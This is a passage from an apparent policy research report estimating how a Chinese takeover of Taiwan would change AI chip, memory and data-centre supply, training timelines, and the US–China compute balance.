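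Slow memory would be a much worse match for Taiwanese logic than for Huawei's. The 950PR can do about 625 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The B300 has the same ratio because its logic and memory are both about five times as fast. A B300-class die with the 950PR's memory would need to do more than 3,000 operations per byte to use its full computing speed, and it would generate text at a fifth of its usual speed. Slow memory would therefore remove much of the advantage of TSMC's process in reinforcement learning, but less of it in pretraining.

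Chinese developers could pretrain on chips with slower memory, such as LPDDR, and keep the scarce HBM for generating text. Huawei has designed its two 950 variants around a similar split for running finished models. But Nvidia's dies have circuits built for HBM, so using LPDDR would require new chip designs, which would take time to prepare for TSMC's process.

### Micron's plants in Taiwan

Micron owns the most valuable memory plants in Taiwan. Its annual filing, *2025 10-K* (2025), states that most of its DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, came from Taiwan that year. In October 2026 the company opened another plant in Taichung to package and test HBM, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026).

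These plants could give Beijing far more HBM than CXMT now produces. Epoch's figures imply a world HBM supply of about 3.2 billion GB in 2026. If Micron's share of the volume matches its 18% share of revenue, it makes about 580 million GB, enough for 2 million B300-class chips, or 5 million H100 equivalents. That is nearly 20 times what Chinese makers can supply, but less than a fifth of what Taiwan's AI logic chips would need.

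Beijing would probably not get all of Micron's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production. As of 2024, Micron made its HBM dies in Japan and only packaged and tested them in Taiwan (Fortune, 2024). Without those dies, Micron's Taiwanese fabs would have to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM and qualify the new product without the company's help. Micron is adding fab capacity at Tongluo, in north-western Taiwan, but does not expect meaningful shipments from there until its 2028 financial year (Micron, 2026). It is also moving some HBM packaging to Singapore, where its plant should start production early in 2027 (Kwon, 2026).

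The memory lines might be easier to keep running than TSMC's newest logic lines. Micron makes HBM3E with a process that predates its adoption of EUV, and CXMT already makes thousands of DRAM wafers a day, drawing partly on the experience of engineers it hired away from Micron. The lines would still depend on American and Japanese equipment makers for parts and service. Even so, capturing a stacking plant and its staff might help CXMT with stacking, the step where it loses most of its output.

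### Whether Seoul would keep selling

South Korea could relieve the shortage much faster than CXMT or captured plants. A tenth of Korean HBM output in 2026 is about 270 million GB, nine times China's domestic supply. That would be enough memory for B300-class chips equivalent to 2.4 million H100s, nearly three times Huawei's total output.

The companies' past sales suggest that they will sell to China when the law allows it. Epoch estimates that Samsung's rush of shipments in December 2024 brought in about $1.4 billion. But Samsung was struggling to get its HBM into American AI chips at the time, so it had an unusually strong reason to sell to Chinese customers. American buyers now take nearly everything the three makers can produce.

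A takeover of Taiwan would change that, because TSMC packages most of those American chips. If Beijing stopped supplying Nvidia and Google, the Korean firms would immediately lose most of their HBM customers, and China would control the plants best able to use the memory. Beijing could also pressure Samsung and SK Hynix directly, since both run some of their largest memory plants in China.

The Korean firms, however, could switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM for servers and PCs, which is also scarce and, as CXMT's results show, very profitable. They also need American chipmaking equipment, so if the South Korean government defied Washington to protect one product line, it would put the country's whole chip industry at risk.

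Beijing seems to think Washington will decide whether China can get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the 2025 trade talks, it asked American officials to relax the controls on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, it did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. China was apparently more worried about memory than about the logic chips that Taiwan makes.

South Korea would be very unlikely to sell China useful amounts of HBM after a war that the United States had joined. After a coerced takeover, it would probably follow American export controls at first. How long it kept doing so would depend on whether the United States was still buying chips from Taiwan, because an HBM embargo would then cut off American customers too. Beijing could offer to keep supplying those customers in return for memory, but it would have to give up part of Taiwan's chip output.

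A settlement that included Washington could solve the problem within months, since the memory makers already supply TSMC's packaging lines, but China would still have to compete with other buyers. Micron has already sold 75% of its 2027 memory output, Kwon reports, and SK Hynix says that demand far exceeds supply. Unless the Korean firms expanded faster than they now plan to, Chinese developers would have to get most of their HBM from supply that would otherwise fill American orders.

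## From chips to training runs

Even with enough memory, Beijing would have to decide which chips the fabs should make, then build them into servers, install those in data centres and start training. If the fabs kept making Nvidia's designs, a first large model could be ready six to 14 months after steady deliveries began. Switching to Huawei's designs would take longer and give less compute per wafer.

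### Nvidia's designs or Huawei's

The quickest option is to keep making the chips the fabs already make. The fabs have the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design, and TSMC's engineers have tuned the production lines for those designs. Chinese developers also know Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the software for programming them, and several Chinese labs appear to have trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Unless a settlement let Chinese firms buy the chips, Nvidia would presumably refuse to fix faults or supply updates, but the existing software would still run.

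The chip designs would become outdated, however. Captured production lines could keep making Blackwell chips for years, but Nvidia would not hand over the designs for later generations. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, on a 1.6-nanometre-class process. Even Rubin might be difficult to produce, since it was only entering production in 2026 and Nvidia's engineers would not be there to solve early problems.

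Google's TPUs would be harder for Chinese developers to use. Google runs most of them in its own data centres, so few Chinese engineers have worked with them. It also connects as many as 9,216 of them in one system through special optical switches.

TSMC has made Chinese-designed chips before. Huawei obtained roughly 3 million dies by deception, buying about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. TSMC did not know the chips were for Huawei. The dies fit both the Ascend 910B, which uses one, and the 910C, which uses two. By Patel and colleagues' figures, all the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained only about 2 million dies, so this purchase alone could have supplied both years.

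The episode shows that TSMC can make Huawei's dies in volume on an older node, but not how quickly Huawei could move to the newest ones. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also had a data-centre processor made on TSMC's 5-nanometre node, which is close to the one Blackwell uses, so its engineers may have some experience with that node. Moving the Ascend 950 from SMIC's process to N3 would still require a new physical layout, new masks and test chips. That work would take at least a year, though this figure is a guess. Manufacturing the first chips would take another six months.

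N3P, TSMC's process, holds twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's best, so redesigning Huawei's Ascend 950 for it might double the chip's performance from half an H100-equivalent (H100e) to one. This estimate is generous, because some parts of a chip shrink much less than others. About 137 dies of the 950's size fit on a wafer. At the defect rate implied by Blackwell's 66% yield, 81% of these smaller dies would work. With two dies per chip and a 90% packaging yield, each wafer would produce about 50 finished chips, or 50 H100e.

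Ratings also overstate how much training Huawei's chips can do relative to Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026), a joint article with the newsletter Tech Buzz China, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of a 910C or a 950DT, the 950 variant with faster memory. By rating, the GB300 is only about three times as powerful as a 910C and five times as powerful as a 950DT. In training, one H100e of 950DTs therefore does 50% to 63% of the work of one H100e of GB300s, and one H100e of 910Cs does only 33% to 41%. The throughput estimates come from an engineering model, not measurements.

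| Design | Time to first chips on a working line | Rated compute per wafer (H100e) | Adjusted for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, 4-nanometre | 5–7 months for new wafers | 46 | 46 |
| Google TPU v7, N3 | 5–7 months for new wafers | 32 | unknown |
| Ascend 910C dies, TSMC 7-nanometre | about 6 months | 17 | 6–7 |
| Ascend 950 redesigned for N3 | at least 18 months | about 50 | 25–31 |

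Choosing only Huawei's designs would therefore delay Beijing by a year or more, and then yield about 40% less training compute from each wafer. Beijing might accept this, given that it has kept most H200s out of the mainland to protect domestic chips and offers lower taxes and cheaper power and water to data centres that use domestic ones. But it could also split production between designs. The 7-nanometre lines could make Ascend dies while the newer lines continued making Blackwell, which would give Huawei time to redesign the 950.

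### Servers, buildings and power

China's largest AI data centres are much smaller than the American ones. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and inferred that four buildings could use 286 megawatts. It checked this estimate against the site's substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate how many chips of each type the site has. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

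Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records how long such a site takes to build. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Two more had opened by August 2026, bringing the total to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. On average, the buildings took about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. Epoch assumes that three months of that went to installing the servers after a building was structurally complete.

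China has larger sites than Horinger, and some were built faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e at a campus of the data-centre company VNET, where ByteDance may own and use the chips. Each of the first five buildings took roughly a year from land clearing to operation. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) puts typical construction times at 12 to 18 months in Ulanqab, compared with 18 to 24 months in the United States.

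Redirection would require building data centers on a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), Colossus 2 hosts about 1.1 million H100e with 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is roughly 1,175 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 475 at Horinger.

| Share of Taiwan's 2026 output | New compute a year (H100e) | Power with Nvidia chips | Horinger-sized campuses |
|---|---|---|---|
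| 100% | 27 million | 23 GW | 135 |
| 50% | 13.5 million | 11.5 GW | 68 |
| 10% | 2.7 million | 2.3 GW | 14 |

With today's Ascends, the same rated compute would need about two and a half times as much power.

National electricity supply would not be the limit. Világgazdaság reports that China now has 24 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity, and The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts data centres at 1.68% of the country's electricity use. Running a full year's output of Taiwanese chips would therefore raise that share to about 3.5%. Inner Mongolia alone has 117 gigawatts of wind power and about 130 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants.

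Finished data centers would be scarcer than electricity. Chinese companies are building or have announced another 50 gigawatts of data center capacity. If they completed all of it over five years, they would add 10 gigawatts a year, nearly enough for half of Taiwan's output. Some existing capacity is underused, though much of it may be unsuitable for the newest chips. Based on the average at Colossus 2, a rack of 72 Blackwells uses about 150 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment. A rack in Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 34 kilowatts. Operators could spread Nvidia's racks out or install more cooling, but either would use up some of the space or time saved by using existing buildings.

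Money might also become a problem before electricity did. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion. If its chips cost $40,000 each, the remaining $18 billion paid for servers, networks, buildings and power equipment, or about $16,000 per H100e. At that rate, using a full year of Taiwan's output would require $440 billion on top of the chips, and using half of it would require $220 billion. China could probably build for less, but the cost would still be large.

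Huawei is strongest in networking. CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and SemiAnalysis judged it arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD then sold. Huawei plans to link up to 8,192 chips in its next system, though Epoch notes that full speed between distant chips isn't guaranteed. Nvidia's designs depend on fast links among only 72 chips and on software that keeps the heaviest traffic inside the rack. Beijing would need the matching switch chips and processors for Nvidia's racks, and TSMC makes many of them on the same production lines as the AI chips.

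### Training on Chinese chips

Huawei's software, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature than CUDA. Leading AI companies have pushed CUDA to its limits for years, exposing faults that Nvidia then fixed. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and the shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to. Huawei has published much of CANN's code. Unlike earlier Ascends, the Ascend 950 supports the programming model that CUDA uses, so developers should find it easier to move their programs to it.

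The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Its next large model, V4, came out in April 2026. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that the larger version used domestic chips only for inference, while Cunningham cites a Reuters report that Ascends did some of V4's training. Both could be roughly right if the Ascends were used only for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Much of that work consists of running the model to generate answers, which Huawei's chips do relatively well.

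By mid-2026 Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, had completed the harder part by pretraining LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so training takes far less compute than its full size suggests. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a run over more than 35 trillion tokens in which the team never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Cunningham thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar, because Meituan described chips with less memory than newer Ascends have.

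A standard approximation gives the size of the run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that this training run took about 33 days. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports steady progress of more than a trillion tokens a day. This is consistent with the estimate, since 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days at exactly a trillion a day.

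Training LongCat on Chinese chips took a lot of engineering. Meituan's team divided the work among the chips in six ways and wrote its own versions of some basic operations so that repeated calculations gave identical results. According to 杨, the team cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised the useful share of the chips' computing power by half, but Meituan has not published the starting figures. It has also not published the run's duration or efficiency, so although LongCat proves that Chinese chips can train a large model, it is unclear whether they can do so cheaply.

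The Chinese developer Z.ai has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data center that contains only Chinese chips and will train its GLM models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, citing a single-source Bloomberg report. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference but has no current plans to train on them, TechNode (2026) reports. At a much smaller scale, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a stable 800-step run that fine-tuned the smaller V4 model on 128 Ascend 910Cs.

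Taiwanese chips would make the largest difference in pretraining. Cunningham calculates how long it would take to do a run the size of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, assuming K3 used as much training text as LongCat. The final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five days. Those GB300s are equivalent to about 125,000 H100s, an amount of computing power that Taiwan normally produces in less than two days.

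Developers with that much compute would presumably train larger models instead of finishing early, so final runs would still take one to three months each. In three months, a site with a million H100e of GB300s could in theory do about 140 times as much computing as the K3 run used.

Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of all the compute that goes into developing a model. Developers use most of the rest to test designs, prepare data and train smaller versions.

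### Dividing the chips

Beijing would have to decide who got the chips, and there is little evidence of how it would choose. In a leaked transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly described an allotment of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Official exceptions that let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent import H200s are another precedent for allocating chips company by company.

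The simplest policy would be to let developers buy what they could afford, which would favour the big internet companies. Beijing could instead set quotas, or put most of the chips into one or two national clusters. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that to compete, Chinese companies would need to concentrate their compute more than any American lab does, and that their rivalry makes this difficult. If Beijing controlled the supply, it could force them to concentrate it, but it would have to choose which company to favour and leave others with hundreds of millions of users short of chips.

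Whether Beijing concentrates chips or spreads them among developers matters more when output is low. At a tenth of Taiwan's normal rate, ten equal developers would each get 270,000 H100e a year. If half of that served users, each would have 135,000 for training and research, an eighth of Colossus 2. One favoured developer with half the total would have 1.35 million, more than Colossus 2. At half of Taiwan's normal output, all ten could have a site of that size within a year, so Beijing would have much less reason to concentrate chips.

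Serving users could take up a large share of the chips. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle its inference demand in mid-2026 and much of its post-training, but the company now plans to install ten times as many. It would make sense for Chinese developers to serve users on Ascends and keep the chips with Nvidia's designs for pretraining, because Nvidia's GB300 outperforms the Ascend 950DT by only about three to one in inference. DeepSeek and Moonshot already appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Chips from different makers are also hard to combine in a single training run because they use different software and networks.

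The split can change over time. Servers that answer users during the day can generate practice answers for reinforcement learning at night. Pretraining is less flexible because it needs thousands of chips to work together without interruption for weeks.

### From the first chips to a finished model

The timeline below starts when the packaging lines begin steady deliveries. The time for buildings comes from Epoch's records and the construction times above, and the pretraining time for Huawei's designs comes from Cunningham's range. The times for tuning, experiments and post-training are mostly judgements. DeepSeek's releases give some guidance on post-training, because a much improved version of its smaller V4 model came out about three months after the preview, with the same design and size.

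| Step | Nvidia designs (months) | Huawei designs (months) | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the design to TSMC's newest nodes | 0 | 12 or more | While the fabs restart |
| Construct buildings and connect power | 12–24 | 12–24 | While the fabs restart |
| Test model designs and prepare data | 3–12 | 3–12 | Before deliveries, on existing chips |
| Collect chips and install servers | 3–6 | 3–6 | As deliveries arrive |
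| Tune and debug the cluster | 1–2 | 2–6 | Partly during installation |
| Final pretraining run | 1–3 | 1–5 | After tuning |
| Post-training and testing | 1–3 | 1–3 | After pretraining |
| **First deliveries to finished model** | **6–14** | **7–20** | |

The totals count only the last four steps and assume that the first three are complete when deliveries begin. That assumption is reasonable if the fabs have stopped, since a restart would take at least seven months and Beijing could use the time to build. It is weakest for a negotiated settlement, because deliveries of existing designs could begin at once. Unless Chinese companies had built enough data center capacity in advance, many chips would go unused for a year or more.

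If a coerced takeover stopped the fabs, the first large model trained on new Taiwanese chips would come roughly one to three years after the change of control, including the time needed to restart the fabs. After a war that left the fabs largely intact, it would take two to five years. Both estimates assume access to Nvidia's designs, enough memory and foreign suppliers that agree to serve the fabs.

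Finished chips seized on the island could be used sooner than new ones, because they would not depend on restarting the fabs. If Beijing found the 1 to 2 million H100 equivalents that might be there, and had boards, switches and buildings ready, Chinese developers could train a model on them within 6 to 14 months of a takeover, possibly before the fabs' equipment was repaired.

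## What the United States and China would each lose

Even if China got no usable chips from Taiwan, it could gain on the United States, because American developers depend more heavily on the island's fabs. With the fabs idle, the new compute American developers add each year would fall from about 14 times what Chinese developers add to about five times. The ratio could instead move in America's favour if Chinese chip plants lost their foreign parts and chemicals.

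### How long the American stock would matter

The chips already in American data centres would keep working. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's installed AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January. This year's chips add about 33 million, for a total of nearly 50 million. If the United States holds its usual 72% share, it has about 35 million, between 7 and 8 times the 4.6 million that Chinese developers own or rent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio much higher, at roughly 16 to 1.

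The total compute of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so an existing stock of chips quickly loses importance. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though it may only be a lull between chip generations. Without a disruption, the industry might ship about 67 million H100e in 2027, including about 48 million to the United States. If the United States lost nearly all of its share, American developers would end 2027 with less than half the compute they would otherwise have had.

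How long the existing stock of chips would keep the United States ahead depends on how fast China added its own. Assume the United States added none and China started at 500,000 H100e a year, roughly what it could make without foreign memory. If Chinese output then grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent global pace, China would match the American stock in about five years. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's output without foreign memory to be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, or about a million H100e. That implies growth of about 40% a year, at which China would need almost ten years. With Taiwan's full output, China would need about 14 months.

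### What the United States could still make

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, including dies for Nvidia's Blackwell, but most of the output that customers have announced is for other products. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). In a crisis, Washington could press TSMC to reserve the plant for AI chips.

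Packaging would then become the main obstacle. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* reports that Blackwell dies from Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for final assembly, and that the American plants that could take over that step open in 2028 and 2029. The American firm GlobalFoundries will make interposers, but its agreement with TSMC doesn't cover bonding the chips to the interposer, mounting them on a substrate or testing them, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June that is meant to expand packaging and testing in the United States.

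TSMC gave the dates below for its 3-nanometre fabs on its October earnings call, as reported by Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) and NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026). Amkor has announced the date for its second phase.

| Plant | Product | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries, New York | Interposers | First half of 2028 |
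| Amkor Arizona, first phase | Packaging and testing | 2028 |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre logic | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, own packaging | Packaging | 2029 |
| Amkor Arizona, second phase | Packaging and testing | Construction complete by end of 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre logic | By the end of the decade |

Intel's alternative to CoWoS is already available in the United States and could help sooner than the new plants, but a chip designed for CoWoS would need a new package design. Using Intel's or Samsung's fabs for the logic would take even longer. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two fabs in Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Even with all the projects now under way, the United States would have only about 10% of the world's chipmaking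 capacity in 2030.

The Arizona fab depends on Asia. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, report that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have not set up in Arizona and that 87% of the company's employees work in Taiwan. An outage at a local gas supplier sent impure gas into the plant and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC has reported slightly better yields in Arizona than in Taiwan. But the early production was mostly dies of around 100 square millimetres, so those yields are weak evidence about Nvidia's dies, which are eight times as large.

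Beijing could also retaliate. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials, and about 90% of the rare earths they need, from China. Powell, in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, worries more about nitrogen trifluoride and tungsten hexafluoride, gases that fabs use continuously to clean chambers and deposit metal. Beijing has suspended its October 2025 export controls on rare earths only until 10 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic but argues that mineral reserves and second suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage.

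About 5 million H100e of this year's output may come from outside Taiwan, based on the 15% share assumed earlier. A reasonable guess for the first year after Taiwan's fabs stopped is half that, or 2.5 million, because the United States has no domestic source of silicon interposers yet. The total could be as low as a million if the remaining packaging lines ran short of parts. Memory would not be the limit if South Korea's plants kept working, because they would supply far more HBM than these lines could use.

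### Would other firms catch up in 20 months?

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives no details of the 20-month estimate it cites, such as whether catching up means matching TSMC's technology or replacing its output. The two would take very different amounts of time.

Another foundry could plausibly deliver its first chips in twenty months, since moving a design and making the first chips would take at least a year and a half. Twenty months is also long enough to equip a fab whose building is already standing. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment would start to arrive at the second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026, less than a year before TSMC now plans to begin volume production there.

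Replacing the volume would take much longer. TSMC took more than three years from the start of construction to reach volume production at its first Arizona fab, even with full support from its engineers in Taiwan. Packaging has been slow to expand too. In September 2023, with nothing disrupting its suppliers, TSMC expected to take a year and a half to meet demand for CoWoS packaging, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Three years later it still can't fully meet demand.

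TSMC is also still building mostly in Taiwan, where it plans 13 plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term. An estimate in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* puts the American share of TSMC's advanced chips at under 15% by then. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) describes plans for ten, but the later ones won't produce anything for years.

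Still, 15% could come close to Taiwan's present AI output if it all went to AI. Of TSMC's 3.4 million N3 and N5-family wafers in 2025, 15% is 510,000, which at 46 H100e per wafer could supply about 23 million H100e a year. Packaging those chips would take about 56,000 CoWoS wafers a month, more than 40% of TSMC's entire capacity today. **American and allied plants could therefore perhaps replace Taiwan's 2026 output of AI chips by 2029 or 2030.** They would have to stop making most phone and PC chips, build packaging lines faster than they now plan to, and operate without TSMC's headquarters. If Taiwan's output had not been lost, the industry would by then have been producing several times as much.

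### What a conflict would cost China

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that China is becoming less vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan. But nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented abroad and another fifth is smuggled, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A conflict would affect each source differently.

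| Source | Compute in 2026 (H100e) | Existing chips | New supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.1 million | Lost | Stops |
| Smuggled | 0.9 million | Kept | Mostly stops |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 2.6 million | Kept | Imports stop, domestic production continues |

China would lose its rented compute first, because Washington and the operators could easily cut off Chinese tenants' access to American chips in Malaysian data centres. Smugglers would lose their source of new chips and many of their routes. One of those routes appears to run through Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

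China would lose little if licensed imports stopped, since Beijing already keeps out most H200s and could release those reportedly held in Hong Kong. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips too. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer more, because they have no other business to fund them through a long gap between models.

Huawei's production would also shrink. It will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e. About 990,000 of those chips use Chinese HBM or slower memory, and they provide about 500,000 H100e if each is rated like an Ascend 950, at roughly half an H100e. The other 380,000 or so H100e depends on foreign memory, which is running out anyway.

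Chinese fabs would face a slower but more serious problem if they lost foreign equipment, parts and photoresist. Output could fall within the first year, and the lack of new machines would limit expansion after that. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new Washington think tank, that stopping exports of chipmaking tools now could leave China making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The projection assumes that American firms keep their own suppliers, so the ratio can't be applied directly to a scenario in which they lose Taiwan's output.

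The investment bank UBS expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. If so, Beijing would have less to lose from a conflict with each passing year. But the domestic share could reach 90% partly because imports had collapsed, and Huawei would still make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

### Epoch's exposure model

China's economy as a whole has more to lose from a chip shortage than the US economy does. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch traces chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and models both a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

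In the standard version of this method, a matrix A lists the value of each input that an industry needs to produce one dollar of output. If f is final demand, the goods that households, governments and other final buyers purchase, then total output x satisfies:

x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse captures indirect purchases, such as a chip inside a brake controller that a carmaker buys. Analysts can model a cut in chip supply and trace the shortage to the industries that use chips. Ordinary tables combine chips with computers and other electronics, which hides some of these links. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses newer tables that list chips separately.

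China's greater exposure probably comes from its factories, which put imported chips into a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances. If a phone plant in Shenzhen ran out of processors, the loss would add to China's exposure but would not directly affect AI training. The United States could therefore still lose more AI compute than China, despite the 2.7 figure.

Input-output tables also have weaknesses when a shortage is sudden. They measure inputs by value, so a cheap chip that can halt production of an expensive car looks unimportant. They usually assume that firms can't switch suppliers or draw on stocks, although many big American technology companies could operate for several months on the chips they have, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*.

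Two other estimates also show a larger loss for China than for the United States, but only about one and a half times as large. A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, also described by World Trade Scanner, found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cause first-year losses of 6.6% for the United States and 11% for China, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but those figures include the effects of halted trade and shipping.

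A deep recession would leave less money for data centres in both countries, but Beijing could order state banks and companies to keep funding them. China could therefore protect its AI spending better than the United States, even if it suffered the larger economic loss.

### New compute before and after

At this year's rate, American developers add about 24 million H100e a year, 72% of the world's new AI compute. Chinese developers had about 2.9 million at the end of 2025, counting rented chips, and have since added about 1.7 million, for a total of 4.6 million. The American and Chinese figures come from different counts, and the Chinese count is especially rough.

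| First year | United States (H100e added) | China (H100e added) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 2026 rate | 24 million | 1.7 million | 14 to 1 |
| Taiwan's fabs idle, central estimate | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 5 to 1 |
| Fabs idle, packaging elsewhere mostly fails | 1 million | 0.5 million | 2 to 1 |
| Fabs idle, plants elsewhere keep their full output | 5 million | 0.5 million | 10 to 1 |
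| Fabs idle, plants elsewhere keep their full output, Chinese output halves | 5 million | 0.25 million | 20 to 1 |

In the central estimate, the United States keeps about 10% of its normal supply and China keeps 29%. To gain relative to China, the United States would have to keep the larger share. If China still made 500,000 H100e, American developers would need about 7 million, more than plants outside Taiwan could plausibly finish in the first year. Whether the United States gains or loses relative to China therefore depends mainly on how well Chinese chip plants would run without foreign support. With 2.5 million H100e of new American compute, the United States would gain only if Chinese output fell below about 180,000. With 5 million, Chinese output would have to fall below about 350,000. That is 30% less than 500,000, a drop that a shortage of photoresist and spare parts could well cause.

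The comparison also depends on how many chips China would have received in peacetime. If the November rules had already ended all renting and smuggling, China would add little more than Huawei's 880,000 H100e in peacetime, and the ratio would start at about 27 to 1. China's relative gain from a fall to 5 to 1 would then be much larger, even though Chinese developers would have no more chips than in the central estimate.

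The American lead in installed compute would grow at first, from under 8 to 1 to about 10 to 1, because losing the rented chips would reduce China's stock to 3.5 million H100e. A year later the lead would still be about 9 to 1. Rhodium Group expects a peacetime lead of between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030 if Washington lets American cloud companies serve Chinese customers. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, Rhodium expects between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Idle fabs could therefore leave China further behind in total compute than a permissive American policy would.

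## How far the extra compute would move Chinese models

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the best American ones. If Beijing took half of Taiwan's normal chip output from the start of 2027, and had enough memory to finish the chips, Chinese developers could probably cut that lag to two or three months by mid-2028. A tenth of the output would shorten it by only about a month. If the fabs stood idle, the lag would stay about the same or grow, and models would improve more slowly in both countries.

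### The lag at the end of 2026

Mint reports a six-month lag for recent Chinese models, meaning that the best Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model did six months earlier. Most measurements are close to that figure.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

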